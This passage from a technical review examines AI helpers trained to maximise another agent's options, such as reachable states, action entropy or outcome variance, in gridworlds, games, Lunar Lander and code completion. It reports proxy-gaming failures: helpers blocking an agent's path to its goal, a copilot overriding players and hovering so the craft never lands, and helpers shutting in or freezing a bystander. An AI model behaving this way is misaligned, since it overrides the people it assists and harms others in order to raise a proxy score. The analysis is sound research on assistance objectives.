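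All of this assumes that the person controls the choice. Foster points out that if a mortal enemy picked from the menu, a person would judge it by its worst item, and a longer menu could only do harm. *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse* (Gekker and Piggins, 2009) considers a diner who has never eaten monkfish. A diner who chooses the dish can ignore the monkfish, but if the dish is picked at random, a cautious diner may prefer a menu without it. Extra options can also harm a clumsy assisted agent, which may stumble into a state it would never have chosen.

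### Valuing a menu by its expected best item

Pattanaik and Xu wanted to capture the value of freedom in itself. The case for a helper is that options are useful to an agent whose goals it doesn't know, and a different line of work fits that better. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Someone with a single known preference would have no reason for the second attitude, because the combined menu is only as good as the better of the two. Kreps showed that such choices make sense if the person is uncertain about their own future tastes. The economist Kenneth Arrow later attached explicit probabilities to the possible tastes. If $u_i$ is the person's utility function in case $i$, and $p_i$ the probability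 of that case, a menu $A$ is worth

$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i \max_{x \in A} u_i(x).$$

The person learns which case holds and then takes the best item, so $V(A)$ is the expected value of that item. The formula also works for a helper, except that the helper is uncertain about someone else's goals.

Counting is a special case of this approach. Foster observes that Arrow's ranking can reduce to the number of items when every order of preference is equally likely. For instance, if each item's worth is drawn independently from the range 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, the best of $n$ items is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, or 1/2 for one item, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. More items are always better, as in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, because swapping the items changes nothing. The same symmetry underlies Turner and colleagues' theorem.

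Even then, the gains shrink quickly, and a tenth item adds less than 0.01. This matters when a helper must choose between four certain options and an even chance of one or nine. A helper rewarded for the plain count would gamble, because the gamble gives five options on average. But the best item has a higher expected value with the four certain options, 0.8 compared with 0.7. The logarithm of the count is also higher, at 2 bits compared with an average of about 1.6, which is a reason to prefer it as a reward.

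The formula's drawback is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard versions of Kreps's model can't separate tastes from beliefs. Doubling the utilities for one goal and halving its probability leaves every $V(A)$ unchanged, so even a full record of someone's choices between menus would not show how likely each goal is. Those choices also need not reflect averaging, since Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that a preference for larger menus is equally consistent with extreme pessimism about one's future tastes.

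### Ten near-identical outcomes or two distinct ones

Suppose a helper can open only one of two doors. Opening door A would let the assisted agent bring about any of ten nearly identical outcomes, while opening door B would let it bring about either of two that have little in common. The helper doesn't know the agent's goals, so it treats the value of each distinct kind of outcome as an independent draw between 0 and 1, as above. The ten outcomes behind door A are of one kind, so they share a single draw, though their values may differ slightly from it.

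| Score | Door A: ten near-identical | Door B: two distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes | 10 | 2 |
| Logarithm of the number, in bits | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| Expected best item, if the ten are worth exactly the same | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Expected best item, if their worth differs by up to 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Expected best item, if all ten are independent | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Door A has many more options, but door B has the higher expected best item, because door A's ten outcomes are nearly identical and having all ten is worth little more than having one. If the individual differences between them are evenly spread over a range of width $w$ around zero, door A's expected best item is worth $0.5 + w(10/11 - 1/2)$. This exceeds door B's value only when $w$ is above about 0.41, which is too wide a spread for the ten outcomes to count as nearly identical.

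Different beliefs about the agent can reverse the result. If the helper has reason to expect that the agent values the kind of thing behind door A at 0.8, it should open door A, though one such outcome would be almost as good as ten. Near-duplicates are also useful as spares. *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* values a menu by the best item in it when some items may disappear before the person chooses. If each outcome behind the two doors disappears independently with the same probability, and the ten behind door A are worth exactly the same, door A becomes the better choice once that probability passes about 37 per cent.

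In a gridworld, the ten outcomes might be neighbouring cells of an empty room. Discrete choice counts each cell separately, however little the difference matters to the agent. Designers can merge such states before counting, much as Salge and colleagues ignored the arrangement of the blocks in their block world. But they must first decide which differences could matter to the agent, which requires some view of what its goals might be.

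## What did helpers trained on option counts do?

Most of the evidence comes from four small simulations that Franzmeyer and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. These are early results, and every assisted agent was a program rather than a person. In the gridworlds, the foraging game and the tag game, the researchers first trained the assisted agent on a task with its own reward. They then froze its policy, so that it stopped learning, and trained a helper whose reward was a measure of the assisted agent's choice. They judged the helper by how well the assisted agent did at its task.

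### Doors and dead ends

The door scenario puts the example from the first section on a small grid. Only the helper can work the switch, and the assisted agent always starts on the opposite side of the door from the apple. In the dead-end scenario, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a passage with no other exit. The assisted agent needs no help there, so this scenario tests whether the helper stays out of its way.

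Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the helper with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. They recorded only whether the assisted agent got the apple. They compared the helper with one that moved at random, one that received the assisted agent's own reward, and the method of Du and colleagues at several horizons.

With a long horizon and the high discount factor, the helper walked to the switch and stayed there, and the assisted agent reached the apple. The same settings worked in the dead-end scenario, where the helper settled in a distant cell and left the passage free. But with a short horizon and the high discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance to the passage and kept the assisted agent from its goal. Discrete choice and entropic choice led to the same behaviour.

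The helper needs both a long horizon and a high discount factor to open the door. With a horizon of one step, the door changes the assisted agent's score only when the agent is right next to it. With a horizon of 12, an open door adds cells to the count even when the agent is much further away. The discount factor matters because the helper has to walk to the switch first. If the switch is four steps away, a gain on arrival has a weight of 0.24 with a discount factor of 0.7, but only 0.0001 with a factor of 0.1. A learning algorithm will struggle to detect a gain that small, and a slight advantage closer by can outweigh it, though in theory any gain could still make the walk worthwhile.

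### Why the helper blocked the passage

Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute the blocking to the low choice scores inside the passage. The helper keeps the assisted agent out because the agent would have few options there, even though it wants to be there.

An invented layout shows how the two settings combine. A room has three rows and four columns, and a passage three cells long opens off the middle of a short side. The apple is in the passage's last cell, and the assisted agent stays there once it arrives. When the agent reaches the room cell in front of the passage, the helper can either stand in the passage's first cell or stay in a far corner of the room. The table gives the helper's discounted total of discrete choice from that moment on.

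| Horizon | Discount factor | Passage free | Passage blocked | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | Free |
| 1 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 13.3 | Blocked |
| 3 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 11.1 | Free |
| 3 | 0.7 | 28.0 | 33.3 | Blocked |
| 12 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 13.3 | Free |
| 12 | 0.7 | 46.7 | 40.0 | Free |

With a horizon of one step, the agent in front of the passage can reach five cells if the passage is free and four if the helper is in it. Further in, it can reach three, and at the apple two. A helper with the low discount factor gives most weight to the present step, where blocking removes one cell from the agent's reach. A helper with the high discount factor also gives weight to all the later steps that the agent would spend at the apple with a score of 2, so it does better by holding the agent at 4. Even if the agent took the apple and came straight back to the room, blocking would still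 score higher, at 13.3 against 12.4.

With a horizon of 12 steps the problem disappears, because an agent at the apple has time to walk back to any part of the room. Its score is 14 wherever it stands, since it can reach every cell except the helper's. Blocking the entrance cuts off the whole passage and reduces the score to 12.

Franzmeyer and colleagues treat the failure as a tuning problem and recommend a long enough horizon with a high enough discount factor. This works in their grid, but how long is enough depends on how far the agent must go to get back out, and no horizon is long enough if it can't get out. Suppose the passage in the example has a one-way entrance. Once inside, the agent can reach only the three cells of the passage, so with a discount factor of 0.7 the helper's total is 21 if it lets the agent in and 40 if it doesn't. A factor of 0.1 would make the helper prefer to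 let the agent in, but a helper with a factor that low also fails to open doors. The settings that worked best in the experiment therefore serve an agent badly if it wants to finish something and leave for good.

### Foraging for apples

The next test used level-based foraging, a game for studying cooperation. Two agents move around a grid with apples, and they can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained two agents together on a shared reward, then froze one agent's policy and used that agent as the assisted agent. From this test on, they used only immediate choice, measured as the entropy of the assisted agent's next action, because distributions over states many steps ahead took too much computation.

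Before training any helper, they checked whether the assisted agent's reward was higher when it had more immediate choice. With a partner that moved at random, the agent's immediate choice averaged 19.1 per cent of its maximum, and its reward 4.0 per cent. With a cooperative partner, the figures were 55.3 and 94.3 per cent. For example, if an agent has five actions, those levels of entropy are equivalent to an even choice among 1.4 actions with the random partner and 2.4 with the cooperative one.

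This check compares only two conditions, so almost any measure that differs between a useless partner and a good one would have passed it. The likely reason for the difference is specific to the game. An agent that needs a partner walks to an apple and waits there, repeating one action, so its entropy is low. A cooperative partner ends the wait, and the agent then crosses the grid to the next apple, often with several equally good routes to choose from, which raises its entropy.

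In other settings, the correlation between action entropy and reward is weak or negative. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) compared several measures with the rewards of language-model agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the rank correlation between action entropy and reward was only 0.09 across 16 combinations of model and type of site. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, it was −0.54, though across only six data points. Small models produced many different invalid actions on τ-bench, which raised their entropy without completing the task. Estimated empowerment correlated better with reward, at 0.39 on WebArena and 0.71 on τ-bench.

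*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a stronger negative relation in a game where agents share a single key and must leave it behind for one another. Among agents trained with a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, policy entropy and collective success had a correlation of −0.89, although entropy varied very little. Both works compare an agent's own entropy with its own or its group's success, and neither trains a helper to raise that entropy, but they show that the agreement in the foraging game does not always hold.

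Training a helper is a better test than the check because it shows what happens when the helper is trying to raise the score. Franzmeyer and colleagues paired the frozen agent with a new helper, which received no reward for apples and learned only from the assisted agent's immediate choice. By the end of training, the assisted agent was collecting about as many apples as it did with a supervised helper, which had direct access to the assisted agent's reward, and far more than with a random helper or one trained only to explore. In this game, then, a helper could raise the assisted agent's entropy substantially only by doing something close to what the agent needed.

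### Protecting an agent from pursuers

The tag game takes place in a continuous arena rather than on a grid. Pursuers earn a reward for catching the assisted agent, which loses reward when they catch it or when it crosses the boundary. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the pursuers and the assisted agent first, froze them, and then added three helpers. The helpers could see everyone but were invisible to the pursuers and the assisted agent. Each helper's reward was again the entropy of the assisted agent's next action.

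The measure of success was how often the pursuers caught the assisted agent in an episode. They caught it least often when the helpers were trained on immediate choice. These helpers learned to shield the agent from its pursuers, and did better than random helpers, no helpers, and helpers that had learned from the agent's own reward.

Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helper without the reward did better than the one with it because it got useful feedback more often. The supervised helper receives a large penalty when a pursuer catches the agent and almost no feedback in between, so it can't easily learn which of its many earlier moves caused the catch. The other helper is scored on the entropy of the agent's policy, which changes from step to step, so its score rises as soon as it drives a pursuer off.

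On this explanation, the result reflects how much easier option counts are to learn from than the agent's own reward. It doesn't show that they are a better guide to what the agent needs. With perfect training, no helper could earn more of the agent's reward than the supervised helper, which was trained to maximise it. A designer who knew the goal could also give frequent feedback directly, for example by rewarding the helpers for the distance between the agent and its nearest pursuer. The supervised helpers were therefore a weak baseline, although a realistic one, since designers often have only an infrequent reward to offer.

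To speed up training, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the helpers a small penalty for leaving the arena, so the helpers' reward was not purely a measure of choice. The penalty is unlikely to explain the result, because helpers trained on it alone did much worse, and adding it to the supervised reward did not close the gap. The researchers also slowed the pursuers down, which probably made protection easier but doesn't bias the comparison between helpers, because they all faced the same pursuers.

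### Sharing resources

Gridworlds and tag both involve movement, so counting reachable places is a natural choice there. A fourth test involved sharing resources instead. The failure rate was 0.336 with a random helper, 0.081 with a supervised one, and between 0.071 and 0.082 with helpers trained on the measures of choice, depending on the measure.

The standard deviations were near 0.18, more than twice the average failure rate for the trained helpers. A failure rate can't be negative, so a spread that wide suggests that most runs had few failures and a small number had many. It also makes small differences hard to detect. If 0.18 is the spread between independent runs, the gap between the random and the trained helpers would reach twice its standard error with about four runs of each kind. A gap of 0.01, like the one between the best choice measure and the supervised helper, would need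 about 2,600. The data support the claim that helpers trained on choice did much better than chance, and they are consistent with these helpers having matched the supervised one. They are not evidence that any measure of choice was better than the others, or better than supervision.

### What the assisted agent's behaviour gave away

Franzmeyer and colleagues set out to build a helper that learns by watching. In the foraging and tag games, though, they calculated its reward from the assisted agent's actual policy rather than from observations, so that errors in estimating the policy would not affect the result. This is a reasonable way to test the objective on its own, but it leaves open whether a helper could have learned the same behaviour by watching.

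The estimate would have been difficult. On a field of 64 cells, two agents can stand in 4,032 different arrangements, even ignoring where the apples are. A tally like the one for the gridworlds would have few or no entries for most of these arrangements. The helper would need a learned model of the assisted agent's behaviour that could generalise from one arrangement to another, and the model's mistakes would carry over into the helper's reward.

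Using the policy raises a further problem because the assisted agent had learned it from its own reward, so the policy's entropy may carry information about that reward. The helper's score never changes for an agent that chooses all actions with equal probability, so all the variation in the score came from what the assisted agent had learned.

In the tag game, suppose the assisted agent has five actions and chooses each with a probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the value it has learned to expect from the action. When the pursuers are far away, all five actions are worth the same and the entropy of its choice is 2.32 bits. When a pursuer is close, running away is worth 3 more than each other action, so the agent runs 83 per cent of the time and the entropy falls to 0.98 bits. A helper can therefore raise its score by keeping pursuers away, but only because the agent has learned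 to expect a low value from being caught. If the agent had never been penalised for being caught, the entropy would have been 2.32 bits in both situations.

With the same numbers but a different goal, the helper does harm. Suppose the agent is standing in front of a shut door with an apple behind it. While the door is shut, all the agent's actions are equally valuable, and the entropy of its next action is 2.32 bits. When the helper opens the door, going through becomes worth 3 more than the alternatives, and the entropy drops to 0.98 bits. A helper that maximises this entropy would therefore prefer to keep the door shut.

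The score thus favours help that relieves the assisted agent of an urgent problem, such as a pursuer, and discourages help that gives it one clearly best action. Tag suits this form of immediate choice particularly well because the game is about escaping danger. The fit is less obvious in the foraging game, but there too the agent was more predictable without help.

The helper still did not have the reward function. It received only a single number per step, which did not specify the agent's goal. Watching a competent agent reveals something about its goal, and a helper can reasonably use that information. But success in these two games is weaker evidence that options are useful whatever the goal, because the measure of options already partly reflected the agent's goal. One could test that idea by training the assisted agent on several tasks in the same arena, including some where success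 makes it more predictable, and training a helper with the same kind of score each time.

The gridworlds come closer to testing the original idea, since their scores depend on which cells the agent can reach. They are also the smallest environments, and the ones where the wrong horizon made the helper hinder the agent.

### Replications and later uses

By late 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the foraging, tag or resource results, and few researchers have trained helpers on these measures since. Some later work shares the aim but uses a different objective. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) cites maximising another's possible states as one definition of altruism, but proposes maximising the rewards of everyone the agent knows, which again requires estimating those rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without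 Inferring Rewards* trains helpers on a learned estimate of effective empowerment, which is meant to favour the states a person may want to reach over the full set of states they could reach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise describes an altruistic agent as one that maximises another's empowerment.

Yang and colleagues did the closest thing to a follow-up, training helpers on discrete choice and entropic choice as well as on estimated empowerment and the measure from Du and colleagues. They point out that helpers in the earlier experiments could mostly just move around, without rearranging the environment, and that the researchers did not measure what happened to anyone other than the assisted agent. In tag, the only others present were the assisted agent's pursuers.

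Yang and colleagues therefore added a bystander with a goal of its own. In each of four small grids, the assisted agent and the bystander both earn a reward for reaching a star. They don't compete, because they can stand on the star together and neither one's reward depends on the other's. The helper moves blocks. In two grids it has a body and must walk up to a block to push it. In the other two it has no body and can move any block from a distance, and in one of these it can also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time.

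The helper's scores assume that the assisted agent picks its actions at random, so they can't include what the agent has learned about its reward. This avoids the problem with the foraging and tag games. The helpers still raised the assisted agent's choice or influence in all four grids. The geometry of these small grids was evidently enough for the helpers to learn from, without information about the goal.

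The bystander lost influence in all four grids, whichever of the four measures the helper had learned from. In the first grid, the helper freed the assisted agent by pushing a block into a hallway, where it shut the bystander in. The helper could also pull blocks, but it left this one there. It could have helped the assisted agent just as much by stepping aside. In the grid with the freezing action, the helper used that action more and more as training went on. The helper's reward had no term for harming the bystander, but a bystander can get in the assisted agent's way, and one that can't move takes up less of the space the agent might want to use.

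Yang and colleagues designed the four layouts to bring out this effect. Each has a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one agent can pass through at a time, and the assisted agent starts out trapped in a corner. The results show that a helper trained on option counts can harm a bystander, but not how often it would do so in layouts not chosen for the purpose. A broader test kept the first grid's walls, blocks and starting positions and moved only the star and the key to it. The bystander lost influence in 106 of 110 versions, and the four exceptions all had the star in the hallway. That test used only the empowerment objective, so it doesn't show whether helpers trained on discrete or entropic choice would have done the same.

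## What can replace the count when outcomes cannot be listed?

A program can't list every position of a spacecraft or every way a document might continue, as it can list the cells of a gridworld. In the tag arena, where positions vary continuously, Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring only the entropy of the assisted agent's next action. Other researchers still looked several steps ahead but replaced the count with something that works in continuous spaces.

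Counting outcomes is uninformative when they cannot be listed, because two simulated courses of action almost never end in exactly the same place. If a program simulates ten random flights of a drone, it will usually find ten distinct end points, whether the drone starts in open air or in a narrow shaft, so the count reflects only the number of simulations. Designers can divide the space into cells and count those instead, but the result then depends on the cell size, since cells can be large enough to hold all ten end points or small enough to separate them all. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state. A vehicle described by two position coordinates, two speeds, a tilt and a rate of rotation has a million cells if each quantity is split into just ten intervals.

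### Measuring the spread of outcomes

Du and colleagues started from the sampled count that Salge and colleagues had used in their block world, and measured how far apart the end points lie instead of how many there are. For each state $s$, their method takes these steps:

1. Start a simulator in $s$, choose actions at random for $T$ steps, and record the final state.
2. Repeat this $N$ times.
3. Take the variance of the $N$ final states.

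For a single coordinate with end points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and average $\bar{x}$, the outcome variance is

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

Suppose four simulated flights in open air end at −3, −1, 1 and 3 metres from the starting point, which gives a variance of 5. In the shaft they end at a tenth of those distances, so the variance drops to 0.05, while the count of end positions is still 4.

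When a state has several coordinates, the published algorithm puts the coordinates of all the end points into one list and takes the variance of that list. Taken literally, this adds a term unrelated to options. If every flight ended at the same point, 0 metres across and 10 metres up, the list would contain only zeros and tens, with a variance of 25, even though the drone had only one outcome. Subtracting each coordinate's own average first would remove the term.

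The helper then learns from a reward with two parts,

$$R(s) = R_{\text{original}}(s) + c\,V(s),$$

where the original reward covers whatever does not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and the weight $c \ge 0$ sets how much the person's options matter beside it. The weight has no natural value, because variance has units. Measuring the drone's position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies $V$ by 10,000, so designers have to tune $c$ afresh for every environment.

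The method needs a simulator but doesn't search over ways of choosing actions, and $N$ can be small. That made it fast enough for Du and colleagues to train a helper while a person was playing.

### What the variance assumes about noise

The end points of random simulations differ for two reasons: the actions differed, or chance intervened. If $A$ is the sequence of actions and $X$ the final state, the variance splits accordingly:

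$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid A)\big].$$

Only the first term reflects what the agent can influence. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the noise is equal in all states, so the second term adds the same amount to every score and does not change their order. They also assume a high signal-to-noise ratio, so that the first term makes up most of the total.

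A reviewer of an earlier draft by Du and colleagues gave an example in which it is a bad assumption that noise is equal across states. A powered wheelchair can take its user over a pedestrian crossing, which almost certainly ends on the other side of the road, or straight through the traffic, which could end in many ways. Going through the traffic has the larger outcome variance, so a wheelchair trained to maximise that variance might choose it. In the final version, Du and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

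Du and colleagues' evidence that the variance resembles empowerment is a comparison on a pendulum, for which earlier work had already calculated empowerment. Both measures are highest when the pendulum stands upright, because a small push can then send it either way, and comparatively low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. Du and colleagues show the two colour maps side by side but don't measure how closely the maps agree, and they leave a rigorous study of the variance measure to later work.

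### Moving blocks out of the way

Du and colleagues first tested their approach in a gridworld where a simulated human walks straight towards a goal and heavy blocks stand in the way. The helper can move a block to any free neighbouring space. It sees the human and the blocks but not the goal. In one set-up, two blocks trap the human in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround the human in the centre. Each helper had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the human did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

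The experiment compared the two option-based scores with goal inference from a list of candidates. In the published results, "empowerment" is the logarithm of the number of distinct states in which the human and the blocks ended up across 1,000 simulated random trajectories. The program did not search for a channel capacity, so the experiment in effect compared two substitutes for empowerment.

| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
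|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Logarithm of the sampled count | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Outcome variance | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

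Goal inference did best when its list was short and correct. With a wrong or very long list, it failed in about half the trials in the centre because, as described in the first section, the helper put a block on the goal and the human stopped moving. Both option-based helpers almost always succeeded, but they were slow. In the centre, the human needed 3.5 times as many steps with the variance helper as with one that was given the goal. The averages leave out failed trials, so the low step counts for goal inference with a long list come only from the half of the trials in which it worked.

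Using the variance took 68 per cent more steps than using the count in the corner and 40 per cent more in the centre. Du and colleagues attribute this to the variance being a cruder measure, which occasionally led the helper to block the goal. They also suggest combining the methods, because a helper that had wrongly put a block on the goal could free the human by switching to the option-based score.

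The set-ups favour option-based scores in one respect. A human shut in by blocks has to get out before pursuing any goal elsewhere, so almost anything that adds options also helps. Another reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues made a similar point, that in both its environments more reachable states directly improve the chance of success, and asked for tests with hazards or obstacles.

Franzmeyer and colleagues later ran a harder test of the published code on their own door and dead-end grids. They kept the recommended settings and varied only the horizon, from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and left the passage free at horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. At the code's original horizon of 10, the helper failed in both. Discrete and entropic choice, by contrast, had worked best with the longest horizon.

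Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the score mixes both agents' options, which would reward the helper for its own variety as well as the human's, but they did not test this explanation. They were also comparing a competing method with their own, and searching over that method's other settings might have improved its results. Still, a method that works at only one of twelve horizons would be hard to use in an environment where nobody yet knows the right horizon.

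### Sharing control of a spacecraft

The main test of outcome variance used human players. In the video game Lunar Lander, a player steers a spacecraft with a main engine and two side thrusters and tries to land between two flags, whose position changes from game to game. Beginners usually crash. Building on earlier work on shared control, Du and colleagues added a copilot, a program that receives the player's input and replaces it only when it estimates that the player's action is worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The copilot isn't given the position of the flags, but it has a record of the player's last 20 actions.

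One version of the copilot learned from a reward for landing at the flags. The other received the same reward plus 0.001 times the outcome variance, calculated from ten random simulations at each state. Du and colleagues chose this weight because it worked best among values from 0.00001 to 10.

They first tried both versions with simulated pilots, each with a different weakness. After training a copilot with each pilot, they tested all the combinations and reported the best copilot for each pilot. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

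| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without the variance bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no actions | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random errors, which did worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. The pilot that takes no actions can't benefit from greater control, so its rise from 5.9 to 9.7 per cent must come from the copilot's own flying. In states with a high outcome variance, the craft is apparently also stable and safely above the ground, so preferring those states helps whether the pilot or the copilot is flying.

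Twenty people then took part in the user study. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first so that improvement with practice would not favour either one. The copilots had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats its actions, and they kept learning as each person played. On average, people landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot (standard deviation 9 points) and 33 per cent with the copilot that had the bonus (standard deviation 7 points). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.0001$).

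The result shows that adding outcome variance to a task reward is useful. It is weaker evidence that a helper doesn't need to know the goal, because both copilots earned a reward for landing at the flags and could partly infer the flags' positions from the player's recent actions. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues called the set-up a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance, and asked why the reward included landing at all. The study also compared the two copilots only with each other, so it does not show how much better people did with a copilot than alone.

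The players' answers to a questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7, fit the landing rates better than they fit the idea of preserving autonomy. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55), and this difference remained significant after correcting for the seven questions asked. They also reported more control over the craft (4.7 against 3.6) and less overriding of useful commands (4.5 against 5.35), but neither difference was significant after the correction. When asked which copilot they preferred, players leaned slightly towards the one with the bonus, with an average of 4.9 where 4 was neutral, although the most common answer was 7. Some commented that it stabilised the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters.

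### Why the copilot hovered

As Du and colleagues increased the weight on the variance, the copilot concentrated more on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and the spacecraft never landed.

Hovering follows from the reward, because a craft high above the ground can end up in many places, while one about to touch down will end up in much the same spot whatever the player does. Landing also ends the game, which stops the bonus. A reviewer of the earlier draft by Du and colleagues had asked whether the bonus gave the copilot a reason to prevent landings.

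Invented numbers show where the balance tips. Suppose a landing is worth 100 and ends the game, hovering has an outcome variance of $V$ at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering indefinitely is then worth

$$\frac{cV}{1 - 0.99} = 100\,cV,$$

so the copilot prefers to land only if $cV$ is below 1. A limit of 1,000 steps hardly changes the total, because rewards that far ahead have almost no weight. If $V$ is 5, a weight of 0.001 leaves landing far ahead, and a weight of 0.3 is already enough to keep the craft in the air.

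The failure resembles the blocked passage in the dead-end grid, since in both cases the goal lies in a state with few options. A longer horizon solved the problem in the grid because the agent could walk back out, but a landed spacecraft stays where it is. Du and colleagues' only remedy was to give the outcome variance a small weight, which works because the rest of the reward already favours landing. If the outcome variance were the helper's whole reward, reducing its weight would not help, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best.

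### Estimating entropy from the distance between neighbours

Like outcome variance, entropic choice can avoid counting. It works in continuous spaces if someone can estimate the entropy from samples. A common method measures how far each sample lies from its nearest neighbours. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates that samples in crowded regions have closer neighbours than those in sparse regions, so these distances can stand in for the unknown probability density.

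If $x_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of sample $x_i$, the estimate, apart from constants, is proportional to the average logarithm of the distance, in the form given by *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025):

$$\hat{H} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big\|x_i - x_i^{(k)}\big\|.$$

Along a line, for example, doubling all the distances adds exactly 1 bit, which is correct because the end points now cover twice the length. The method doesn't require dividing the space into cells or assuming a shape for the distribution.

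Distances between raw camera images are a poor measure of how different two states are, since a small camera movement can change every pixel. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) therefore measures distances in a learned representation, a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. It also averages over all $k$ neighbours to make the estimate steadier, and adds a constant inside the logarithm so the result stays finite when two samples coincide. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) instead computes the representation with a network that has random weights and needs no training.

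All of these methods reward an agent for the variety of states it visits itself, as a way to explore. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite the work on random encoders as evidence that state entropy is feasible in large spaces, but they did not use such an estimate in their own continuous environment. A helper would need many samples of where the assisted agent goes from one starting point while the helper's actions stay the same. Observation alone rarely provides these in continuous environments, because the same starting point almost never occurs twice, so the helper would again need a simulator or a learned model. The representation also determines which outcomes count as similar. This can help, because ten nearly identical outcomes no longer score like ten different ones, but if the representation leaves out something the person cares about, the helper will not detect its loss.

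*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that outcome variance is hard to scale to complex states with many dimensions, and uses effective empowerment instead. Estimating empowerment also takes less computation than it did in 2020, when Du and colleagues judged it too slow for use with people. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates it from recorded data, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to maximise a lower bound on it. Both papers concern an agent's own empowerment rather than someone else's.

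### Scoring text by how hard it is to predict

Unlike points in continuous space, text states are distinct and could in principle be counted, but there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a program can continue in $10^{50}$ ways over the next ten tokens. Variance is also of little use, because there is no obvious distance between two programs. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* avoids both problems by scoring the person's next action instead of the outcome.

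In its set-up, the state is the program written so far. The assistant suggests some text, and the programmer accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished. Unless the program is finished, the programmer then types something.

As the second section explained, the assistant learns to write the longest stretch of existing code that a pretrained language model $\hat{\pi}$ finds predictable enough. To produce each training example, the method cuts a finished program at a random point. If $\ell_{1:n}$ are the tokens before the cut, the stretch consists of the next $i^*$ tokens, where

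$$i^* = \max\big\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\big\}.$$

The threshold $\eta$ is measured in bits. Suppose a programmer has typed the start of a loop, and the model gives a probability of 0.97 to the word that opens the range and 0.5 to the variable that sets its length. With $\eta = 0.32$, the value in the simulated tests, the probability of the whole suggestion must stay above 0.80, so the assistant writes the first token and leaves the choice of variable to the programmer. With $\eta = 4$, the value in the study with people, the probability must stay above only one sixteenth, so the assistant writes the variable too. It can then make up to three even choices in a row, which goes well beyond completing only the obvious. Participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer this setting.

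The score resembles immediate choice, since both treat an unpredictable next action as a sign that the person has options. It also shares immediate choice's weakness in the dead end, because it counts actions with the same result as different choices. For example, a programmer might give a variable any of a dozen names, which makes the next token hard to predict even though the program behaves the same whichever name is used.

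One difference is that immediate choice averages over everything the agent might do, while the assistant's score depends only on the token that came next in the example. If the model gave one token a probability of 99 per cent and the author typed another, the score there is at least 6.6 bits, whereas the entropy can be as low as 0.08 bits. The method may therefore stop at a typo as readily as at a real decision.

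The other difference makes the coding method safer. A helper trained by reinforcement learning on immediate choice will do whatever makes the other agent less predictable, which could include confusing it. The coding assistant instead learns to imitate stretches of existing programs. The score only determines where each stretch ends, so training gives the assistant no incentive to make the other agent less predictable.

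### What the coding assistants achieved

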